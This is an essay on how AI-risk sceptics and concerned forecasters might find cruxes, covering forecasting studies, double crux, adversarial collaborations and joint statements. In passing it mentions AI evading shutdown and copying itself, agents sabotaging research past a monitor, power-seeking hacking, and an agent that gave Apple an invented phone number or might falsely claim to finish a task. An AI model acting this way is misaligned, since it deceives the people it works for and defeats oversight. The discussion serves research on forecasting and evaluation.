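A question is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative. The two people usually disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so p has to be a compromise. To get p, the researchers multiply the two people's odds of a "yes", take the square root, and convert the result to a probability.

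### Blake and Yael

The strongest convergent crux concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. In 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question narrowed the gap more than any other question due to resolve by 2030.

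Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael (both aliases). Blake put the chance of a "yes" at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Now | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap, in points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Both would become more worried after a "yes" and less worried after a "no". They would never meet in the middle, and a "yes" would drive them further apart, because Yael would move much more than Blake. The question counts as convergent only because a "no" is more likely. Pooling their two probabilities gives a 22.17% chance of a "yes", so the expected gap is

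0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

which is 1.0 point narrower than the present gap. The study's own figure is 1.22 points, or 5.35%. The difference doesn't come from rounding. On the logarithmic scale the gap does shrink by 5.35%, and the researchers seem to have applied that percentage to the 22.7 points.

Even the single point depends on the pooling. With Yael's own probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is

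0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2 ≈ 22.7 points

so she should expect no narrowing at all. Her possible future estimates have to average out to her present one, and Blake's hardly move. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points. Blake thinks the evaluators will probably find nothing and that Yael will be relieved, while Yael thinks that outcome is less likely. The pooled figure of 22.17% is a reasonable compromise, but neither of them believes it.

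If two coherent people agree on how likely a crux is to resolve "yes", they can't expect the answer to narrow the percentage-point gap between their risk estimates, because each person's estimate should stay the same on average. A convergent crux, one expected to bring them closer, therefore has to be something whose likelihood they already dispute. The median sceptic and the median concerned participant gave 70% and 65% to AI reliably writing long programs without bugs by 2030, so there was little reason to expect this question to bring them together.

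It also matters which side thinks an event is more likely. The concerned group was more inclined than the sceptics to expect evaluators to find dangerous abilities. If evaluators don't find them, the concerned group should become less worried. That group was also more inclined to expect some kinds of good news, such as the United States adopting a set of policies to make AI safer. If that doesn't happen, they should become more worried, and the gap between the groups should grow. This explains much of the ranking that follows.

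Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each group should expect the other to learn. For the question about evaluators, the sceptics' median value of information (VOI) was about 120 times as high when the researchers replaced the sceptics' probability of a "yes" with the concerned group's. The concerned group's forecast therefore implied that the sceptics would learn more from the answer than they themselves expected. The two sides could bet on the answer now, without first agreeing about what will happen by the end of the century.

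### How far a sceptic can expect to move

Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will ever give it 1%. Call that chance q. If the day comes, her estimate will be at least 1%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will still be at least zero. Her present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future ones, so

0.1% ≥ q × 1%

and q is at most 10%. It can be that high only if her estimate falls to zero in the other 90% of cases. By the same reasoning, she can give at most a 0.5% chance to ever reaching 20%, the concerned group's final median.

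One sceptic in the study, who had put the risk at 0.000001%, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then concluded that the forecast was probably already too low. They raised it tenfold and later raised it again to 0.0001%, admitting that there was very little logic behind the number of zeros.

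The limit is much looser for a worried person. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% can coherently expect an 80% chance that her estimate will one day fall to 1%, provided that she would become almost certain of catastrophe in the other 20% of cases. So only the worried person can coherently expect to move most of the way towards the other side. This doesn't show who is right, but it means that a sceptic who can't name a *likely* event that would change her mind isn't necessarily being stubborn, though it would be more suspicious if she couldn't name even an unlikely one.

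The sceptics could name several events that would change their minds. One question described two disasters caused by AI. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second, within three years of the first, would kill 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. If both happened by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. In the version of the question on which people spent an hour, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 17%, presumably because some concerned participants expected such disasters to frighten governments into acting. The two medians would then differ by a factor of 13, down from more than 160 at the end of the study. Few events would do more to bring the camps together, but the median sceptic gave this one a 0.25% chance.

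### What each side would find informative

The table shows median results for some of the questions. VOI is given as a percentage of what a perfect question would be worth to the same person. The last column shows how much the gap would be expected to narrow (+) or widen (−) for a typical pair, on the logarithmic scale.

| Question, for 2030 unless stated | Chance of "yes": sceptics / concerned | VOI: sceptics / concerned | Gap |
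|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% / 25% | 0.90% / 1.35% | +5.35% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.00% / 2.04% | +2.11% |
| The computing power needed for top results in a major field of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 2% / 15% | 0.00% / 0.06% | +1.43% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1.15% / 0.43% | +0.57% |
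| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% / 25% | 0.00% / 0.00% | +0.09% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction will very probably exist by 2100 | 20% / 40% | 0.45% / 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% / 65% | 0.00% / 0.48% | −1.01% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.00% / 0.29% | −1.64% |
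| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 0.01% / 1.51% | −1.95% |
| World output grows over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 2% / 43% | 0.02% / 8.93% | −5.34% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% / 20% | 0.00% / 2.43% | −10.33% |

Among the questions for 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics cared most about superforecasters, and the concerned group about alignment researchers. Participants probably thought that if someone whose reasoning they respected had changed her mind by 2030, she must have seen evidence that would also convince them. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their own estimates at all if those researchers changed their minds. One explained that these researchers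 think very differently and hadn't persuaded him so far, so a change in their opinion was no clear reason to change his.

That question was expected to widen the gap more than any other, even though the gap would narrow if the researchers did become less worried. In that case, a concerned participant with the alias Riley would lower their risk estimate from 30% to 15%, while a sceptic called Claire would stay at practically zero. But Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of becoming less worried, and Claire gave it 1%. If they don't, Riley's estimate rises to 33.8%. The expected gap therefore grows from 30 points to about 33 using the pooled probability of about 5%, but stays at about 30 using Riley's own probability.

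The groups disagree about whose judgement to trust, which is some of the best evidence for a clash of worldviews. But nearly all the sceptics and most of the concerned group agreed that a "yes" from the evaluators would be bad news. So there is at least one test that both camps would take seriously, even if its result would not resolve most of their disagreement.

The concerned group's other good questions were mostly about alignment. A theoretical solution to alignment that experts accepted would reduce their median estimate from 25% to 2%, but it wouldn't change the median sceptic's. The sceptics were more interested in whether anyone could build a technology capable of killing everybody, and in demonstrations of AI seeking power. This fits their view that extinction is hard to bring about. Research on one side's main uncertainty might therefore do little to persuade the other.

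Some events that feature heavily in public debate would do little to change either group's mind. More than half of each group saw no connection between 4% American economic growth and the danger from AI. Some noted that growth was about that high in the late 1990s, so it would hardly prove that AI had transformed the economy. The median person in each group also would not have changed their view if AI systems alone had written successful apps and published review articles, or if the government had required tests before companies could deploy AI.

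A question about instrumental convergence failed for a different reason. Both groups considered the idea important, but the question required only four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing it, and participants thought these would be easy to produce. One participant had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have found an example. So a low score can mean that the question was badly worded rather than that its subject is irrelevant.

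Whether explosive growth will occur was the most informative question for the concerned group, but the answer won't settle the dispute while participants disagree about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five. Those who found growth reassuring reasoned that people could get so much work out of AI only if they had learned to control it. Others thought that AI able to do so much would also be more dangerous.

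### How far to trust the scores

With only eleven people in each group, chance had a large effect on the ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven at random from the real participants, with repeats allowed. The questions about explosive growth and the opinions of alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group. For the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three quarters of the samples, but the order of most questions was largely due to chance.

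People's conditional forecasts also changed when they thought for longer. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant expected the pair of AI disasters to raise the probability of existential catastrophe to 37%. After an hour on nearly the same question, the median forecast was 17%, the figure in the earlier example, so the disasters had gone from a serious warning sign to a mildly reassuring one. Participants also may not react to events as they predict. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to barely change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

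Two people can also imagine different events when they consider a "yes" answer to the same forecasting question. If the question is whether an AI has resisted being switched off, a worried person may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture something harmless that technically meets the definition. They would report different conditional probabilities even if they would react identically to any particular incident. More precise wording reduces this problem but can't remove it.

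The study also didn't cover the combined effect of several surprising events. One can't just add up their separate effects, because many of the events would tend to occur together. A model that could evade shutdown, for instance, would probably be good at other worrying things too. Five such signs might have less effect than the sum of their separate scores, or the fifth might convince someone who had explained away the first four.

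### Looking for better questions

There may have been stronger cruxes that nobody in the study thought of. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, searched for them more systematically between May 2022 and October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would considerably change that estimate. The interviewer could then ask what would matter next if one of these events happened, so the answers formed a tree.

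The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews and had eight superforecasters estimate how much each answer would change their views. They then compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information (VOI) than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among later ones, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

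The best question asked whether, by 2050, AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. To the superforecasters, it was worth on average 6.3% as much as a perfect question. The best question for 2030, worth 3.6%, asked whether AI systems would take away the rights or property of large numbers of people, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voters from taking part in a national election. The best platform question was worth only 0.28%.

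This is encouraging, because most of the people interviewed were worried experts and the judges were comparatively sceptical superforecasters. Worried people can evidently think of events that would matter to sceptics when asked. But the platforms' questions were a low standard to beat, since platforms choose questions for general interest and don't try to make them informative about extinction. Only eight judges took part, and they made quick estimates of very small probabilities. The study also compared the questions by VOI, which doesn't show whether the answers would bring the two sides closer together, since an answer that moved the sceptics might move the worried even further in the same direction.

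All these scores also depend on people predicting their own reactions. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) measured actual reactions instead in *CruxBench*. They had eight AI models propose cruxes for 293 questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. When a crux resolved, they compared the average market price in the 24 hours before with the average in the 24 hours after. More capable models proposed better cruxes, but even the best three only narrowly beat a baseline that used random moments. Good cruxes seem hard to find even for ordinary questions about the next few months, so it isn't surprising that 22 people failed to find a decisive one for 2100. The method needs an active market that resolves fairly soon, so it can't be used directly on extinction.

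A list of questions may also fit one person's way of thinking better than another's. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes two imaginary people: Arjun, who thinks about how competent institutions are in general, and Bernice, who judges a government separately in each kind of crisis. Arjun may see questions about two different crises as almost the same question, while Bernice needs the answers to both. The essay suggests that each of them forecast on the other's tree of questions. They could then see whether they disagree about the probabilities, how much each event matters, or which events belong together. In the AI dispute, this might show a sceptic which of a worried person's many alarming signs that person regards as the same sign.

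### How the questions stand in December 2026

The answer to at least one of the 2023 questions is now "yes" under its written criteria. The question was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. An AI would count as responsible if a panel at Open Philanthropy judged that someone had identified the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, with Anthropic's models in November 2026. He spent months guiding them, but this doesn't rule out a "yes" because the criteria assume that a person writes the prompts.

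The sceptics had given this result a 20% chance, and the concerned group had given it 10%. If both groups react as they predicted, the proof will hardly affect their dispute. The median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% with such a result and 0.10% without it. The concerned group's median was 20% with it and about 24% without it, so they may be slightly reassured. These were ten-minute forecasts, and people who have now seen the proof may feel differently.

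The question about writing code is open to dispute. The proof consists of millions of lines of checked Lean, so AI has arguably written far more than 10,000 lines without a bug. But the question is whether AI can do so "reliably", and one success over several months doesn't establish that. Ordinary software also has no equivalent of Lean that could certify an entire program as bug-free.

The same kind of argument could arise over another question, whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows power-seeking behaviour. For this question, a single act of hacking or an attempt to manipulate people counts as power-seeking. Suppose a company catches an AI agent breaking into another computer and stops it. The behaviour qualifies, but if the same model keeps working for other customers, a worried person and a sceptic who agree on every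 detail of the incident could still disagree about whether the company disabled the system.

The evaluators' question has stricter criteria. Evaluators have to conclude that the best models have all three abilities, in real conditions or in tests that closely resemble them, so an agent that got round its restrictions once would not be enough. Even so, "avoiding deactivation" could mean renting space from several cloud companies so that one copy survives when another is shut down, or breaking into well-defended private computers, which is much harder. If evaluators disagree, a panel has to work out what most of them believe. A "no" would be only weakly reassuring if few people had looked for these abilities.

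A "no" also reassures people slowly. Suppose Yael thought a "yes" was equally likely in the first and second halves of the period, and the first half passed without one. Her estimate of the chance of an eventual "yes" would fall from 31.5% to 18.7%, and her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 22.9% to 21.5%. After years without a "yes", the gap between her estimate of catastrophe and Blake's would have narrowed by about a sixteenth.

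Many of the other questions can't be scored before 2030. Some depend on surveys of superforecasters, scientists or the public that year. Another compares AI with a team of ten superforecasters on 100 questions in 2030, so it remains open even though AI forecasters have come close to the best human forecasters. The question about American growth depends on an average over the whole period.

Some forecasters have published new estimates since 2023, but the changes aren't always to their probability of catastrophe, which these questions were meant to shift. The *AI 2027* team, for example, moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward during 2026. That forecast is about when AI will become powerful, and someone could accept it without changing her probability of catastrophe. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) offers a more direct way to look for changes in that probability. In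 August 2024 the site opened the extinction question to the public with four of the most informative questions from the interviews, and asked for forecasts of extinction both with and without each event. When one of those events happens or fails to happen, anyone can compare new forecasts of extinction with the earlier conditional ones. McCaslin and colleagues propose the same check on their own forecasters as questions begin to resolve in 2030. If the evaluators have found nothing by then, Yael's estimate should be close to 19.4%, unless she can say what else has changed.

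## Opponents who look for their point of difference together

The researchers in the 2023 study chose the wording of the questions, and even the best question would narrow a typical gap by only about one percentage point on average. Opponents might do better by working out together exactly where their reasoning divides. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit, taught a technique for doing this, called double crux, at workshops on reasoning and published an account of it in 2016.

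### How double crux works

Suppose Luis believes a claim, A, and Nora denies it. They look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about. Luis would give up A if B turned out to be false, and Nora would accept A if B turned out to be true. Ideally, B is more concrete and easier to check than A. CFAR divides the search into five steps.

The first step is to find a disagreement, which may be only a difference in confidence. Luis thinks an AI company can safely let its AI agents run experiments overnight with nobody watching, and Nora thinks it can't.

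They then make the dispute specific by defining their terms and choosing a test case. Luis and Nora decide to discuss one company and the agents it has now. They take "nobody watching" to mean that a second AI program monitors the agents and no person looks at the agents' work until morning. Some disputes end at this point because people discover they meant different things, and CFAR counts that as a success.

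Next, Nora and Luis each list their cruxes privately, then compare lists. Nora worries that the agents might sabotage the research without the monitor catching it, and that engineers might stop understanding their own systems. Luis trusts the monitor and thinks the engineers can catch up in the morning. The monitor is on both lists, so they try this as B: "The monitor catches at least 95 of every 100 acts of sabotage that testers plant."

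In the fourth step, they imagine learning the answer and ask whether it would change their minds. Nora realizes she would still object if the monitor scored 97, because a capable agent might try something subtler than the testers did. So they change the test to have the agents themselves try to get harmful changes past the monitor. Now Nora would drop her objection if the monitor caught 95, and Luis would drop his proposal if it caught far fewer.

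As a last step, if nobody could run this test, they would look for a claim C on which B depends, and repeat the process until they reached something they could investigate.

CFAR considers finding B to be progress even before anyone tests it, because both people now agree about what depends on what. Suppose Luis and Nora each think the arrangement has a 90% chance of being safe if the monitor passes and a 10% chance if it fails. Luis gives a pass an 85% chance, and Nora gives it 20%. Their probabilities that the arrangement is safe are then

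Luis: 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 10% = 78%

Nora: 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

They are still 52 points apart, but the whole gap now comes from their disagreement about the monitor. Once they know the result, they will both be at 90% or both at 10%. No question in the 2023 study came close to producing such agreement, because sceptics and concerned participants disagreed greatly about what the answers would mean.

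### How much evidence there is for it

CFAR admits that its instructions are weakest on how to find cruxes. For some people and subjects, it says, a position quickly starts to feel fundamental and impossible to break down. A hinge commitment may feel this way, but so can a belief when someone has forgotten their reasons for it. CFAR suggests that someone who can't say why she believes something should describe what she expects to happen if she is right, since this may reveal her causal assumptions.

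A person can also respond to evidence without having a single crux. CFAR mentions someone with eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. She would keep the belief after an opponent refuted three of them, but give it up after he refuted a fourth. A sceptic or a worried person who can't name one decisive question about AI may be in the same position.

The evidence that double crux works is mostly the impressions of the people who teach it. In its 2016 account, CFAR said that even clumsy attempts seemed valuable, and asked readers to send in their experiences. Duncan Sabien labelled the material "Preliminary/tentative" in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook. CFAR (2021) says in the handbook that it doesn't know what happens when people try its techniques using only the text, and guesses that usually not much happens.

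Even good results at workshops would be hard to interpret. CFAR says double crux requires people to be curious, assume good faith, accept that they might be wrong, and believe the question has a true answer. People like that might make progress with any method. A fair test would randomly assign pairs who disagree to double crux or to ordinary conversation. It would also use questions whose answers the researchers could check later, because otherwise a method that merely made people more agreeable would look successful.

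### Joint studies in other sciences

Scientists who disagree can go further and run a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who originated the idea of adversarial collaboration, took part in one about whether money makes people happier. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had found that happiness rose with income but levelled off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that happiness kept rising, by about the same amount with each doubling of income.

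Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, re-examined Killingsworth's data together and found that both earlier studies had been partly right. Kahneman and Deaton had asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people gave the happy answer, so the questions couldn't distinguish a contented person from a delighted one, and mainly picked up differences among unhappy people. Killingsworth had measured happiness on a continuous scale. In his data, happiness leveled off as income rose only among the least happy 20%. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that it stopped rising for them at about $100,000. It kept rising steadily for people in the middle, and rose faster above $100,000 for the happiest.

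The agreement doesn't prove that the two opponents got the answer right, and an outsider may still need to check an account that suits them both. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that they took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from Killingsworth's data. They also fitted separate lines below and above the threshold without requiring the lines to meet. Among the unhappiest 15%, this produces a sudden jump in happiness at $100,000, which doesn't fit their explanation.

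A larger collaboration, the Cogitate consortium, tested two theories of consciousness. Its members included leading proponents of both. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain makes information about it widely available, and the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how closely a system's parts are integrated, and its proponents expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain. The consortium published its results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

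*Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes how proponents and neutral researchers agreed in advance what would count as passing or failing, then recorded the brain activity of 256 people in three different ways. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, but the researchers didn't find it. The same sites had responded strongly when the image appeared, so insensitive instruments can't explain the failure. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the brain, and they didn't find that either. The consortium still declined to call either theory refuted, and supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data.

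Both sides had accepted the test and soon had an answer, so those two conditions are not enough to end a dispute. The income researchers were asking about the shape of one curve, but each theory of consciousness makes many claims. Its supporters can therefore revise the claim behind a failed prediction and keep the rest. That can be reasonable once, but it becomes harder to defend if they have to do it every time. The AI worldviews resemble the theories of consciousness more than the income question.

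A more recent collaboration used AI to help design the test. People shown a set of faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. Two groups of psychologists disagreed about whether people overestimate more when that group is also a minority in their own community. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models to organise both sides' claims, identify the main disagreements and propose experiments. The researchers refined the proposals and ran two experiments in which they varied both the minority shown and the participants' community. Participants overestimated more when the minority shown was also a minority in their community. After seeing the results, the two groups of psychologists were closer in how confident they were in the main hypotheses.

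This is a clear success for joint experiments, but we can't tell how much the language models contributed, because Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration. They suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer, but that may be harder in a dispute about AI, since people who think language models could deceive us might not trust one to summarise the case for worrying about them.

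Clear victories seem to be rare. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects, and none said the results had favoured the other side more. The researchers also knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. An arbiter of several projects thought this was fair, because the results usually showed that both sides had exaggerated. A less flattering explanation is that people interpret even jointly produced evidence in their own favour. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) complains that such projects don't overcome human bias and often conclude only that more research is needed. The survey may make the method look better than it is, since nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

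The scholars recommended choosing an open-minded opponent, appointing a neutral arbiter, and writing down the methods and predictions before starting. These precautions help most when the question is narrow enough for one study to answer, as it was in the disputes over income and minority faces. But answering a narrow question about AI may do little to show which worldview is right.

### The workshop that could not find a disagreement

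In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop to find narrow questions on which the AI camps would disagree. Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. They looked for near-term predictions on which the two sides held strong and opposite views, and were all surprised to find none.

Carlini then drafted a joint statement from conversations with both teams at the workshop and elsewhere. The two teams revised it until everyone felt it represented their views, and Asterisk published it in November 2025. It contains eleven points of agreement, about half of them on policy. The table shows some of the main ones and what the teams still disagreed about.

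| Subject | Both teams | *AI 2027* team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing ones within a few years | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | High scores don't mean that AI can do the job |
| Reliability | AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks at the end of 2029 | The flaws will probably be gone within ten years | They will probably last much longer |
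| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029 | It will more likely than not arrive within a decade | It would require slow feedback from the real world |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and it shouldn't be the only defence | It is vital for strong AGI, because other controls will probably fail | It helps, but other controls can help manage AI too |

Both teams thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is a bolder forecast than one might expect from people who call AI a normal technology.

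The agreement on reliability was equally surprising from people who expect superintelligence. Neither team would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time but wouldn't send the customer to London. An AI system might get lost on the airline's website, fail to book anything, and then falsely report that it had finished the task. Both teams also thought AI might still be too unreliable in 2029 for work where failure is unacceptable.

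The workshop failed mainly because the two views differ sharply only once AI approaches strong AGI. When the statement appeared, the median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland. Both sides therefore expected the next few years to look much the same. Events before 2029 cannot help us choose between two theories if both give those events the same probability.

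In practice the theories don't match so exactly. In a 2026 exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland objected to the author's claim that the two views "do not diverge" before strong AGI. He thought there would be evidence beforehand, but that people would have to interpret it carefully. The author agreed and changed the sentence to say that they do not diverge "much".

Small differences in what two views predict can add up to strong evidence. Suppose each year brings several independent observations that are 1.3 times as likely on one view as on the other. One such observation should barely change anyone's mind, but ten that all favor the same view multiply the odds by 1.3¹⁰, or about 14. Lifland worried that people wouldn't change their minds in practice, because there may be no single obvious result. Someone who dismisses each observation as too weak would miss the combined effect.

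The agreement about the near future has also become less secure. Both teams had expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. But in November 2026, Lifland's team forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. If the workshop took place today, the teams might well find the near-term disagreement they couldn't find in 2025.

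### When one side's crux is not the other's

Even a clear disagreement about the near future may not be a double crux. Recursive self-improvement is central to Scott Alexander's case for rapid change, but not to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view, because they think the main obstacles to such change lie outside the laboratory.

Suppose Alexander and Narayanan each give recursive self-improvement a 50% chance over some period. All the probabilities here are invented to show how mismatched cruxes work.

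| Chance that AI rapidly transforms society | Now | If self-improvement happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 45% | 80% | 10% |
| Narayanan | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Gap, in points | 39 | 70 | 8 |

The answer would change Alexander's mind a great deal and Narayanan's only a little. If self-improvement happened, their views would end up much further apart, although Narayanan would be somewhat more worried that he was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded roughly this about their actual view.

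The speed at which businesses adopt AI has the opposite problem. It matters a great deal to Narayanan and Kapoor, but the *AI 2027* team also expects fairly gradual adoption before strong AGI, so slow adoption in the next few years would be weak evidence against that team's view. Rapid adoption would be more informative, but the two sides would have to agree on what counts as rapid.

The exchange on Second Thoughts shows how difficult that can be. Lifland thought AI companies' revenue growth showed that many businesses were adopting AI quickly. The blog's author replied that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, then about $60 billion a year, was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but low for AI as capable as benchmarks implied. Both statements can be true, because Lifland was comparing the revenue with that of earlier technologies and the author with the models' apparent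 abilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor think direct conversation can prevent some of this confusion. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they say they took part in eight to ten moderated discussions in a year and found them more useful than written rebuttals. Participants can ask for explanations immediately, and they are less afraid of asking a stupid question because they edit the conversation before publishing it. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's own impression, but it fits CFAR's advice to explore an opponent's reasons before attacking them.

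CFAR would also tell the two camps to look for another claim beneath the one that divides them. One candidate is how much of AI research would remain slow after AI had automated the rest. *Amdahl's law*, a rule about how far speeding up part of a process speeds up the whole, makes the question precise. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

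times as fast. Suppose AI does its part of the research 100 times as fast. If that part is 80% of the work, research as a whole becomes only 4.8 times as fast. If it is 99%, research becomes about 50 times as fast. Someone who expects explosive progress and someone who doesn't could accept the same formula and disagree about f.

This is a better candidate for a double crux because the two camps could measure parts of it now. It wouldn't resolve everything, since very fast AI research might still change hospitals and other businesses slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automation will lead to explosive progress even inside the laboratory, so evidence that almost nothing in AI research stays slow would contradict an important part of their case.

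### The metrics they promised

The two teams ended their joint statement by saying they were working on metrics to distinguish their two futures before either arrived. The most relevant project to appear since is CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced it in 2026, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, as a way to test AI on long, messy tasks in the real world. Carlini advised on the first test, and Kokotajlo took part in conversations that informed the project. But none of the *AI 2027* team was among its 17 members, so it isn't quite the joint set of metrics the teams said they were working on.

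The first test asked an AI agent to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent wrote the app, posted a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The agent needed avoidable help once, because it couldn't find login details it already had. It also gave Apple an invented phone number. The whole test cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25 of that. Most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

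This is useful evidence about what AI could do in 2026, but it fits both worldviews. A believer in rapid progress can point out that the agent did nearly everything, while Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the invented phone number and the need for supervision. The test would have distinguished the camps better if each had first defined success and estimated its probability.

A second project came closer to the dispute about self-improvement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how researchers asked agents to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents had written and firmly rejected both attempts.

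According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, the agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, they mostly added caveats and carried on. They also stopped with more than half their budget for AI use unspent. This suggests that they lacked judgement rather than programming ability or money.

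The result is tentative because it rests on only two papers, and better models may already have made it out of date. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improvement, which could influence how they design and interpret such tests. They sought collaborators who didn't all share their expectations, and say they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future.

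That would be much better, particularly if the collaborators agreed in advance what they would conclude from a success. Kapoor and Narayanan say that even if AI agents learn to do open-ended research, shortages of computing power, slow real-world experiments or obstacles nobody has noticed yet might still limit progress. Unnoticed obstacles do exist, but a theory is hard to test if its defenders can always appeal to them. An adversarial collaborator could ask them to name the most likely obstacles now and say how much faster research would become if AI overcame them.

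Kapoor and colleagues have since become more interested in the question. In November 2026, they put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on the research agenda of STABL, their new organisation. They want to study it because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of explosive growth. Self-improvement may still matter less to their overall view than to Alexander's, but both sides now want to measure it.

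### Agreeing about what to do

Waiting for a shared test is less of a problem if opponents can already agree on policy. In the joint statement, both teams said that governments should require AI companies to be open about their safety measures, that companies should explain why they believe their systems are safe, and that independent researchers who investigate those systems should have legal protection. They also wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe.

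Each side can support the same rule for its own reasons, so these agreements don't require anyone to change their mind about the future. The *AI 2027* team wants openness partly because it fears that a company could rapidly improve AI in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such rapid improvement, but they agree that it would be dangerous if it happened in secret, and they think openness is useful either way.

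Both sides, including the more worried *AI 2027* team, also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. People learn about AI's strengths and weaknesses by using it, and defenders can use it against threats such as cyberattacks. The agreement covers existing products and doesn't commit the *AI 2027* team to welcoming strong AGI.

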